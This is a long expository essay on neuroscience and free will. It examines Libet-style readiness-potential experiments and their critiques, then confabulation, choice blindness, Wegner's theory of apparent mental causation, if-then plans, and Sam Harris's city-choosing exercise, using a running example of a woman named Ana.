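Libet built on a 1965 discovery by Kornhuber and Deecke, who had recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people making movements at moments of their own choosing. When they averaged the recordings, they found a slow negative shift in voltage, called the readiness potential, that began up to a second or more before the movement. It looked like the brain getting ready to act, but Libet thought it unlikely that anyone consciously intends such a small movement so far ahead.

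To find out, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, recruited six right-handed college students. One student's recordings were too poor to be of much use, so the results come from the other five. Each of them came in for six to eight half-day sessions after a period of training. The student sat in a lounge chair, with electrodes on the scalp and the right forearm, and looked at the center of a small round screen. Near its edge a spot of light moved clockwise past a scale like a clock face. It took 2,560 milliseconds to go round, so one "second" on this dial lasted about 43 milliseconds of real time. A trial went as follows:

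1. A tone told the student to relax and fix her gaze, and one to three seconds later the spot began to move.
2. She let it complete one revolution. After that, whenever she felt like it, she quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand. In most sessions she had instructions to let the urge "appear on its own at any time", without planning.
3. The electrodes on her forearm registered the moment at which the muscle became active. Libet counted this as the time of the movement.
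4. The spot ran on for another half second or more and stopped. She then reported where it had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

The moment the participant reported is called the W time. A single recording is too noisy to show the readiness potential, so a computer lined up the recordings from 40 trials at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

Libet also checked how accurately people could time events with such a clock. In some series the students made no movement and instead reported when they felt a weak electrical pulse on the hand, which came at random moments that the experimenters knew. On average, the times they gave were about 50 milliseconds too early.

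W time came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential usually began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, or about 350 milliseconds before W time. Correcting for the students' error in timing the skin pulse moves W time to 150 milliseconds before the movement and widens the gap to about 400. In series where the students had sometimes vaguely planned to move within the next second or so, the potential began about a second before the movement, but W time hardly changed. The average potential began before the average W time in every series.

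### Libet's conclusion and the conscious veto

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain decides to start the movement, or at least to prepare for it, before the person is aware of any decision. But deciding and preparing are very different. A conscious intention comes too late to affect a decision the brain has already made, but if the brain has only begun to prepare, it may still decide either way, just as someone reading the menu in a restaurant window has not yet decided to eat there. Libet's conclusion therefore requires the start of the potential to be the start of a decision, and W time to be an accurate measure of when the conscious intention began.

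In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet argued that a person can still consciously stop a movement that her brain has unconsciously started, so he did not conclude that free will is an illusion. The corrected W time comes 150 milliseconds before the movement, but a veto is no longer possible in the last 50, because by then the motor cortex is activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for a veto. His students said that they sometimes felt an urge and suppressed it. In another experiment, people who were preparing to move at a prearranged time called it off 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. Libet pictured urges as "bubbling up" in the brain while the conscious will selects which may go ahead, and he noted that most of the Ten Commandments are prohibitions.

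The obvious objection is that the decision to veto might also begin unconsciously. Libet's earlier work suggested that any conscious experience needs about half a second of brain activity. He replied that no theory of mind and brain requires specific neural activity to determine a veto, and that no experiment had ruled out a veto without unconscious preparation. This defense is weak because it exempts the veto from the pattern he had found elsewhere only because nobody had proved otherwise. Schurger and colleagues, in a 2021 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, report that later experiments found a readiness potential before vetoes too. They also cite an estimate that the point of no return comes about 200 milliseconds before movement, roughly when Libet thought the opportunity for a veto began.

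But this estimate also counts against Libet's reason for wanting a veto. If people can still cancel a movement until 200 milliseconds before it, then their brains have not committed to it 350 milliseconds earlier, when the readiness potential begins.

### How solid the timings are

Five students are a small basis for a claim about all human action. In *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) searched for every study that asked people to choose when to move and to report when they intended to move or became aware of moving. They found 43 studies with 804 participants.

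| | Libet and colleagues | Average in Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity begins | 550 ms before movement | 698 ms before |
| Reported intention (W time) | 200 ms before | 122 ms before |
| Reported awareness of moving | 85 ms before | 13 ms after |
| Gap between brain activity and W time | 350 ms | 479 ms |

Libet's figures for brain activity and the gap are for unplanned movements. The averages don't quite add up because each row combines a different set of studies.

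The order of events held up, but only six studies, with 53 people in total, measured the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 344 to 614 milliseconds, and the researchers estimated that the true gap in a new study of this kind could be anywhere from 116 to 842 milliseconds. Studies with smaller gaps also seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the average to 422 milliseconds. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A meta-analysis also cannot show what the early activity is.

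W time itself is easy to shift. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which events after a movement changed when people thought they had intended it. When Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse over a brain region involved in planning movement, 200 milliseconds after people had moved, people dated their intention 16 milliseconds earlier than after a sham pulse. The pulse cannot have changed when the intention occurred, so it must have changed the report. Banks and Isham used a button that gave no feeling of a click and instead played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after the press. The later the beep came, the later people placed their intention. When people watched their own hand on video delayed by 120 milliseconds, they placed their intention 44 milliseconds later.

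So people seem to infer when they intended to move partly from when they think they moved. In two other studies that Braun and colleagues describe, a Libet-like pattern appeared only in people who had first practiced reporting the movement. Those who began by reporting their intention gave about the same time for both. W time also differs between groups, such as meditators and non-meditators.

These shifts are mostly a few tens of milliseconds, too small to close a gap of 350 milliseconds. The larger problem is that W time may mark when a growing intention became strong enough to notice, rather than when it began.

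### Predicting left or right ten seconds ahead

A gap of several seconds would be much harder to blame on misreading the clock. Soon et al. (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, looked for one and also tried to predict which of two actions a person would choose. Participants lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. In 89% of cases they placed the decision within the second before the press.

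The researchers trained a pattern-recognition program on activity in small patches of the brain and tested whether it could predict from earlier scans which button the person would press. It could do so to some extent from two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex, as early as seven seconds before the decision. Because blood flow lags behind nerve activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the predictive activity began up to ten seconds before the decision. The same group later found that they could predict, about four seconds before people said they had decided, whether they would choose to add or subtract two numbers.

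But the program's predictions from these early regions were at most about 60% accurate, and guessing between left and right would be correct 50% of the time. Suppose a friend used Ana's mood on Monday to predict which of two cafés she would choose on Friday, and was right six times out of ten. We would say that Ana had been leaning one way on Monday, not that she had already decided. However, the scanner gives a blurred picture, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the early influence was weak.

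The location of the activity also does not show that it was unconscious preparation. In a control experiment, Soon and colleagues told participants when to choose, and the region at the front of the brain already carried information about the choice while participants were consciously making it. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, said in a press release on the news service idw (2008) that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made". He added that researchers still needed to find out whether people could reverse a decision these regions had prepared.

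### How noise can look like a decision

The readiness potential is visible only when researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes that this procedure itself produces the gradual rise. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas constantly fluctuates at random. The instruction to move at some point adds a weak, constant push, and a leak makes earlier activity fade. The person moves when the total happens to reach a threshold.

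A simpler version with a coin shows how this works. Suppose someone keeps a score that starts at 0, adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, and presses a button as soon as the score reaches 3. There are 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, all equally likely. In nine of them the score reaches 3 for the first time on the seventh toss. If we take those nine and average the score after each toss, we get:

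| Tosses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average rises from the first toss and gets steeper toward the end, much like a readiness potential turned upside down. But the coin was fair throughout, and if nobody stopped at 3, the average score over all 128 sequences would stay at 0. It rises here only because we selected the sequences that ended in a press at that moment. Someone who saw only these numbers might wrongly think that a process leading to the press had begun seven tosses earlier.

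The rise doesn't help predict the press, either. After four tosses, six of the nine sequences are back at 0, where they started. From 0, a press on the seventh toss requires three heads in a row, which happens one time in eight.

Libet and colleagues considered an explanation of this kind in 1983, but argued that some bias in the random process would still have to begin when the average potential begins, so the brain would still be initiating the act unconsciously. The coin example shows that this is a mistake, because the average can rise without any bias starting. The full model does include a bias, the weak push from the instruction, but it is present from the beginning of the trial and does not specify when to move. The crossing of the threshold comes closest to a decision, and the model places it within about 150 milliseconds of the movement, near W time.

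Schurger and colleagues tested a prediction of the model in a second experiment. If activity is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest to a sudden signal when their activity is already close to the threshold. Fast responses to unpredictable signals should therefore follow a slow build-up that starts well before the signal, and the researchers found this build-up. Nobody can prepare for a signal whose timing they don't know, so at least some build-ups of this kind are not decisions.

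This does not prove that the model is right in detail. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) acknowledge the objection that a different model can explain the same potential and waiting times. In that model, activity climbs steadily at a speed that varies randomly from trial to trial, and the start of the climb is again not a specific event that triggers the movement.

### Interrupting people before they move

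Another way to test whether the early potential accompanies an intention is to interrupt people and ask. Gavenas and colleagues told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they liked. On roughly half of the trials, a tone sounded at a random moment. Students who had not yet pressed had to hold back and say whether they had been preparing to move. The researchers excluded four students who showed no visible readiness potential and analyzed the recordings of the other 20.

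The potential before the tone was no stronger when students said they had been preparing than when they said they had not. It did build up on trials where they failed to stop and pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds of the tone. When the researchers included these trials with the "yes" answers, those answers seemed to show a build-up too. This may explain why earlier experiments with probes had found a link between the potential and awareness.

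The absence of a link is not by itself a problem for Libet, who also thought that people were unaware of the early potential. The problem is how people seem to arrive at their answers. According to the researchers' computer models, the best explanation is that people who are asked about their preparation take a reading of a fluctuating total. If so, the potential need not mark the start of an intention, conscious or unconscious. *Tuning into the brain* (2025), an analysis of five earlier experiments, reaches the related conclusion that the readiness potential may contribute to people's reports of intention and sometimes trigger them.

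A more meaningful task gave different results. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) asked people to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals, in one minute. A tone occasionally interrupted them between words, and they reported whether they had been about to type and, if so, which word. In two experiments with 51 people, awareness of an intention appeared more than a second before the estimated start of typing. Brain activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before the tone when people reported an intention than when they did not.

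The difference may lie in the tasks. Someone who has thought of "giraffe" knows what she is about to type, while someone who only has to choose when to press a bar has little to be aware of. If Huang and colleagues are right, people can be conscious of a purposeful action much earlier than W time suggests. Brain activity might begin earlier still, but a W time of 200 milliseconds would then be a poor guide to when people become aware of their intentions outside Libet's laboratory.

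### Comparing movement with no movement

Averaging only the brain activity that precedes movements also leaves out every time the same build-up occurred and no movement followed. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, a reviewed preprint in eLife, compare this to studying people who go on a diet. On average, dieters have gained weight beforehand, but they did not decide to diet when the weight gain began, and many people gain weight without dieting.

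In their main experiment, in 2020 and 2023, the researchers recorded brain activity from 15 people as they watched a slideshow of nature photographs. On "manual" trials, viewers pressed a button to go to the next slide whenever they liked. On "automatic" trials, the slide changed by itself after a delay drawn from the viewer's earlier waiting times. Viewers expected a new picture in both cases, but only the manual trials ended with a movement. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish the two kinds of trial using half a second of brain activity, and repeated this at successive moments from before the slide changed until after it.

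The average of the manual trials showed the familiar build-up, starting between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds before the press, depending on how its start is defined. But the program's score, the probability that it would rank a random manual trial above a random automatic one, stayed near the chance level of 0.5 until about 100 milliseconds before the press. The score reached 0.87 just after the press.

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues also compared the last moments before a movement with an earlier stretch of the same trials, as earlier researchers had done. With this comparison, the program seemed to detect the coming movement one to two seconds sooner than when they used the automatic trials. It also seemed to find early signs in simulated noise that contained no signal. Brain activity drifts slowly, so any two moments some time apart will tend to differ, especially if one was selected because it came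 just before a threshold crossing.

The 100-millisecond figure is less certain than the criticism of the older method. It comes from one statistical test, and two other standard methods put the start of the rise at 340 and 440 milliseconds before the press. The researchers attribute these earlier starting points partly to a few unusual participants. One of the two referees whose comments accompany the preprint objects that the argument relies on a failure to find a difference among only 15 people, and that the test might have missed a small early signal. The other points out that the two kinds of trial differed in whether people moved, not in whether they intended to, so the experiment reveals little about intentions. It does show that a build-up that reliably precedes movements can still be a poor predictor of whether a movement will follow.

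### Choices that matter

Libet asked his students to act for no particular reason. In the 2019 paper *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter*, Uri Maoz and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential also appears when people have reasons for their choices. Participants chose between two charities by pressing a button with the left or right hand. In some trials their choice affected which charity would receive $1,000, while in others both charities would get the same amount whatever they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the consequential ones.

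The accumulator model offers an explanation. Random fluctuations can break the tie when nothing favors one option or moment over another, but a person who cares which charity gets the money doesn't need them. Unconscious preparation could still precede consequential choices in a form that scalp electrodes don't register. But the result means we cannot assume that what happens before an arbitrary flick of the wrist also happens before a decision like Ana's.

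### The case for an early decision

People who still think that the brain decides early can point to recordings of individual neurons. A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of huge numbers of cells, and Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that individual neurons might carry an early commitment that their method missed. Triggiani and colleagues review a study of epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. While the patients performed Libet's task, neurons in the frontal cortex changed their activity hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds before W time. In monkeys, some neurons became active between 0.6 and 3 seconds before movements that the animals started themselves, but most of these neurons did not do so before movements made in response to a signal.

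The longest lead time comes from a study of mice. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut and colleagues (2022) report that they could predict, three to five seconds in advance, when a mouse would pull a lever for water. They based the predictions on activity across the cortex, which they found had more structure than random noise. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that the comparison data came from the same trials, all of which ended in a pull, so they cannot show how often similar activity occurs without a pull following.

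Some evidence suggests that brain activity also precedes intentions to act later. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people formed an intention and then waited about two and a half seconds before acting on it. A distinct brain signal began 382 milliseconds before the time at which they reported forming the intention. The accumulator model does not obviously explain this, since the movement was still far off. But people again reported the time from their memory of a clock, and it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from errors in those reports.

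These findings make it likely that unconscious activity influences when people move, and sometimes what they choose, but they don't show that the brain has decided. To show that, researchers would have to find activity that is nearly always followed by movement and is rare when no movement occurs.

### What a late decision leaves open

If the late-decision account is correct and the brain commits to moving only in the last 150 milliseconds or so before the movement, Libet's experiment is no longer evidence of bypassing, because the early potential is not a decision that the brain made without the person. But this would not show that the person's conscious intention causes the movement, because something else might cause both the intention and the commitment at about the same time.

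The account also leaves open whether determinism is true. "Noise" in the model means variation that the model does not explain, which may have definite causes. A coin toss is random to the people watching it, but the force of the thumb and the movement of the air may determine how it lands. If determinism is true, the past fixes each fluctuation in a student's brain, and therefore the moment at which she flexes her wrist, however late her brain commits to the movement. Sceptics such as Harris and Sapolsky lose a vivid example, but this does not affect their argument, which rests on the causes behind every choice. Libet himself considered whether voluntary acts follow deterministic laws to be "the deeper question", separate from his measurements.

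A decision made before the person was aware of it would not refute compatibilism. A compatibilist would ask whether the unconscious process responded to reasons, which is hard to test with Libet's task because the students had no reason to move at one moment instead of the next. They had consciously agreed to take part, and they were following an instruction to let the urge come by itself. If Libet had told them that the next flick of the wrist would give someone in the next room a painful shock, most of them would presumably have kept still. Their reasons would then have affected what they did, even if their brains started each ordinary flick before they knew about it.

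In 1983 Libet and colleagues accepted that their evidence did not rule out conscious control when people deliberate before they act. Libet later distinguished deliberation from the final intention to "act now", and suggested that this final intention may begin unconsciously in every voluntary act. Perhaps Ana's brain began preparing to press "send" on Friday before she was aware of wanting to. The email would still have gone to the company rather than the hospital, because she had spent the week thinking about $5,000 and a promise.

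## Experiments in which people misjudge the causes of their own choices

Ana would say she took the company's offer for the money. Her brother may suspect she wanted to get away from looking after their father. Most of us would take her word over his, because it was her decision and she was conscious while she made it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people deserve this trust, often by influencing a choice and then asking the person why she made it. People often give sincere but false answers, which psychologists call confabulation. Some psychologists go further and argue that people are wrong to think their conscious thoughts cause their actions at all. If they are right, this would be evidence of bypassing, which Libet's timings did not provide.

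### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by in shops which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. The psychologists had found the effect by accident while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They didn't know its cause, but guessed that shoppers might have a habit of looking at everything before choosing.

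In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and then took a word-association test. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real insight, because for some words far more students reported an influence than could have been influenced.

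People also report influences that did not exist. In one experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own actions by judging which causes would be plausible, using shared ideas about human behavior, rather than by looking back at the process that produced the action. In several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, and made the same mistakes. If the participants had been observing their own thinking, they should have done better than outsiders. On this account, people are often right about why they did something, but only because the real cause is one that anyone would have guessed.

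This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The influences they studied were also seldom the only cause of a choice. If 10% of students say "Tide" without learning the word pair and 20% say it afterwards, about half of that 20% would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may be a good explanation for them. Critics later objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. The critics also reanalyzed one of the experiments, in which women judged a job applicant, and found clear evidence that the participants had some access to their own thinking.

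*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to tell us. For instance, the right-hand pair's position might have made it seem softer or better made. A shopper who said she chose it for its softness would then be right about how it seemed to her and about the judgment she acted on. She would be ignorant only of why it seemed that way, which is a much more common kind of ignorance.

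### Reasons for the wrong face

The stocking experiment cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong, because some of them would have picked the right-hand pair in any position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could identify individual mistakes. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter turned the pictures face down, slid the chosen one across the table and, on some trials, asked for the reasons behind the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden card to hand over the rejected face instead.

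People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at once. Including those they reported later, they noticed no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but people still noticed no more than 27% of the switches at once.

The participants explained these choices as confidently, emotionally and specifically as the choices they had really made. Some reasons fitted only the face in their hand and so cannot have led to the original choice, as when someone who had picked a blond woman praised the dark hair. Others fitted only the original face, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the picture they held, so some memory of the real choice had survived. Many were general enough to fit either. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than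 We Can Know* (2006), they wrote that although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, no research program had continued their work.

People might have noticed the switch and been too polite or embarrassed to mention it. Johansson told The Psychologist that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but later work suggests that it explains at least part of the effect. The experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) used a computer instead of a card trick and switched eight pictures per person. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs and mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. The researchers then told them about the switches and asked which trials had been affected. Participants had either mentioned or could now identify 92% of the switches. Ten people had said nothing during the experiment,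 and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. They knew these reasons were false, so the reasons were not confabulations.

The participants' pupils also widened after a switch, as pupils tend to do in surprise, even when people did not mention the switch. However, the evidence that people noticed switches without saying so was weaker in a second experiment, which used 23 people and black-and-white faces like those in earlier studies. The participants mentioned 60% of the switches at the time, and counting later answers raised the total only to 72%. Roughly a quarter of the switches apparently went unnoticed, although the participants had eight chances to become suspicious.

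Embarrassment is also a poor explanation for people's failure to report a switch when speaking up is easy. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces and then click on a reason, such as the eyes or the mouth. Sometimes the face they were asked about was the one they had rejected. Students could click "I chose the other card", but did so for only about one switch in five. For some students, the researchers also staged a computer crash partway through, and an actor came in to fix it. Students reported 28% of the switches over the whole experiment when the actor seemed incompetent, 14% when he seemed competent and 18% when there was no crash. On the first switch after the crash, the rate was 44% with the incompetent actor and 11% with the competent one. People seem to accept the wrong face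 partly because they trust the procedure more than their memory of a choice that hardly mattered to them.

Choice blindness is therefore real but depends heavily on the situation. Marchant and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had made their choice. The effect also occurs after the decision. A man who picked the blond woman may well have picked her because of her hair, even if he later gave a false explanation for a choice he didn't make. Johansson and colleagues point out that the false explanations sound just like the ordinary ones, so one might suspect the ordinary ones too. This similarity is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't cast doubt on all explanations, just as the vividness of some false memories doesn't cast doubt on all memories.

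### Taking credit for someone else's movement

The psychologist Daniel Wegner extended this kind of doubt from people's reasons to their sense of doing things on purpose. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Wheatley asked readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back, think that it will move again, and it does. You would probably begin to feel that you were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think we are in the same position with our own arms and legs. We have a thought about what they will do, see them do it, and infer that the thought was the cause.

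According to their theory of apparent mental causation, the feeling of willing an action depends on three conditions:

- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action.
- Exclusivity: the person sees no other likely cause.

As Nahmias (2005) explains, Wegner took the idea from David Hume, who thought that we never perceive causes directly and only infer them from events that regularly go together. When one of the conditions is missing, the feeling of causing a movement should weaken even if the person is producing it. For example, a dowser's small wrist movements have such unpredictable effects on the forked stick that it seems to move by itself.

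To test priority, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel they had willed something that another person had done. In their "I Spy" experiment, each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate of the experimenters who posed as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, sending a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects, such as a swan and a car. About every 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signaled when to stop. After each stop, the student marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

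The headphones also played words, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the confederate received secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, and the student heard the name of that object before or after the stop. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd 2015) reports an average rating of 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came five seconds before. Ratings were also high when the word came one second before, up to 65 according to *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer 2020), but fell again when it came one second after. These forced stops averaged 52 overall, against 56 for stops that the confederate left to the student.

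The priority condition predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The confederate often failed to force the stop, so there were only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four. The rise and fall was just statistically significant by the usual test. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because neither end of the scale means that the other person made the stop. Students rated stops that were really up to them at only 56, so a score of 52 or 60 is not clear evidence of an illusion of having acted.

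Reimer argues that the students were right to feel involved, because two people moving one board have to keep responding to each other's pushes, so both contribute to every stop. He suggests that students may have been rating how much their hand had contributed rather than whether a thought had caused the movement. Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a word drew the cursor toward the object. On the unforced stops, the cursor was 7.6 centimeters from the named object on average, almost as far from it as when the word named something not on the screen. But the students also said they had often looked for the objects they heard named, which makes it less certain that they played no part in the forced stops.

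In a later experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants took no part in the movement. Each sat facing a mirror, arms at her sides, while another person's gloved arms reached through the sleeves of her smock, so that they looked like her own. Some heard each instruction, such as to wave hello, as the arms carried it out. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they had controlled or willed the movements at 3.00 on average, compared with 2.05 for those who heard no instructions. The feeling of having controlled or willed a movement can thus be manipulated, though even the higher average is below the middle of the scale.

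### From a mistaken feeling to powerless thoughts

Wegner and Wheatley conclude that it is an error to believe our conscious thoughts cause our actions. They also say that the feeling of will "can be an indication that mind is causing action", though not a conclusive one. The second statement does not support the first. A smoke alarm is not conclusive evidence of a fire, because burnt toast can set it off, but that is no reason to think that fires never happen.

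Wegner's case relies on the finding that people can feel they are doing something that someone else is doing, and can move a Ouija pointer without feeling that they are moving it. Nahmias replies that people also sometimes see things that are not there, and sometimes respond to things they are not aware of seeing, but visual experience is still causally connected to what is in front of us. Shepherd makes a similar comparison, noting that visual experiences are easy to manipulate but generally quite accurate.

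Even if the feeling of will is an inference, the inference may be a good one. A thought that comes just before an action, fits it and is the only apparent cause is quite likely to be the real one. Knoblich and Repp (2009) think Wegner is too pessimistic about whether the brain can accurately track what a person has caused. According to Shepherd, the best current models combine many cues, including intentions, the commands sent to the muscles and signals that a movement has gone wrong. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a recent review of research on aging and the sense of agency, concludes that inference after the fact cannot easily replace these bodily signals.

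Wegner also argues that two things that regularly occur together may have a common cause, so an unconscious process could produce both the thought and the action while the thought does nothing. This argument does not depend on how reliable the feeling is. It is possible, but "I Spy" was not designed to test whether it is true. In the forced stops, Wegner and Wheatley varied the student's thoughts while the confederate fixed the outcome, so the student's thoughts could not have made much difference. To find out whether thoughts affect actions, researchers have to change what people think and leave them free to act on it.

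### If-then plans

Research on planning comes closer to this test. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied what he called implementation intentions, plans that link an action to a particular situation. For example, Ana might have the goal of phoning her father more often. Her plan might be that if she has finished dinner on a Sunday, then she will phone him. In experiments, researchers typically ask a randomly chosen group to form an if-then plan and compare them with people who have only the goal.

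Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in a 2006 meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means that the typical person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests also found benefits. The philosopher Alfred Mele has cited these experiments against Wegner as evidence that conscious intentions affect what people do.

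Wegner and Wheatley themselves mention Gollwitzer's idea that once someone has formed such a plan, the situation may trigger the action automatically, without further conscious thought or a feeling of will. If this is correct, Ana's conscious planning on Tuesday can lead her to pick up the phone on Sunday without feeling that she decided to. The absence of that feeling, like its presence, would then be an unreliable guide to whether conscious thought had made a difference.

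Because researchers assign people to groups at random, they can be confident that the instruction to plan causes the difference between the groups, but not that consciousness of the plan does. Anyone who forms a conscious plan also undergoes the brain processes that accompany it, and no experimenter can produce one without the other. A defender of epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, can therefore say that the brain processes alone cause the difference. Separating the two would require a comparison group of people whose brains contained the same plan without their being aware of it. If a conscious plan is a certain kind of brain process, no such group could exist.

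The planning experiments are therefore a problem for modular epiphenomenalism, which attributes conscious intentions and actions to separate brain processes, but they do not refute epiphenomenalism in general. When people change their conscious plans, they tend to act differently, which is surprising if the two processes are unconnected. A defender could still argue that the instruction affects behavior by a second, wholly unconscious route, but would need evidence for it.

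The philosopher Stephen Morris argues that plans would not be enough for free will even if they worked. He imagines two people who have both consciously decided to rob a bank. Outside the bank, unconscious processes make one of them go in and the other go home, and neither seems to have controlled what he did. Morris is right that a vague plan gives a person little control if something unrelated to it settles everything else. But his example assumes that conscious thought plays no part at the last moment. He bases this largely on the results of Libet's and similar experiments, which newer work has made much less convincing. An if-then plan also specifies the moment for acting, which Morris says a general plan leaves to unconscious processes.

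### What confabulation puts at risk

Suppose the company's letter reached Ana after the hospital's, and the later offer seemed better to her for the same reason that shoppers preferred the stockings on the right. She would still say she chose it for the money. Her decision might have responded to reasons even though her account of it was false, in which case she would have stayed if the company had offered $57,000. Or the order of the letters might have settled the matter, and she would have left at almost any salary. She would give the same explanation in both cases, so only changing the salary or the order would reveal the difference.

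For compatibilists who explain free will as responsiveness to reasons, the first possibility is a minor problem and the second a more serious one. The stocking experiment does not show how common the second is, because the four pairs were identical. Position could not have overridden a reason to prefer one pair, and nobody ended up with a worse pair because of it.

Experiments on helping in an emergency are more troubling. Latané and Darley let people overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. According to Shepherd, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 62% when they thought there was one other listener and 31% when they thought there were five. Nisbett and Wilson report that people persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them, however the researchers phrased the question. A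 compatibilist could say that the other listeners were a reason to wait, since one of them might help, but people who deny that something influenced them can hardly have considered whether it was a good reason.

Confabulation harms self-knowledge more than the ability to act for reasons, but a person who misunderstands her own reasons also loses some control, because she cannot correct for an influence she does not know about. If Ana really left to avoid looking after her father, a pay rise at the hospital would not bring her back, and a plan to come home when she has saved enough would probably fail. She would also apologize to her brother for the wrong thing, and he might be right to blame her but mistaken about what she had done.

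Nisbett and Wilson think people would try to overcome influences such as the effect of position if they knew about them. Ana cannot discover such an influence just by thinking harder about why she chose the company. But she can learn about it from psychologists or from a brother who knows her well, and then reread the two letters in the opposite order before she replies.

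## Sam Harris's exercise of thinking of a city

Ana may not be able to learn through introspection why she chose the company. Sam Harris agrees that people are bad at explaining their own choices, but he thinks they can still learn something about free will by looking inward. In a transcript on the website Sloww, he asks people to think of any city in the world and pay attention to what this is like. Several names will probably come to mind. He asks them to settle on one, then do it again with a different city and watch how the names turn up.

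Suppose a reader thinks of Paris, New York and Tokyo, leans toward Paris because she loves it, and at the last moment switches to Tokyo. She did not choose beforehand which three names would come up. She knows perfectly well that Cairo is a city, but it did not occur to her. Harris's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody put pressure on her and she had every city to choose from, so this was as free a decision as she will ever make.
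2. She could not have picked a city she had never heard of.
3. She could not have picked Cairo either, because the state of her brain did not bring it to mind, and she had no control over that.
4. She doesn't know why she picked Tokyo over Paris. Even if the reason was that she remembered eating Japanese food the night before, she cannot say why she remembered it, or why it didn't make her want a change.
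5. So her conscious mind did not make the decision but only witnessed it.
6. If there is no free will here, there is none anywhere.

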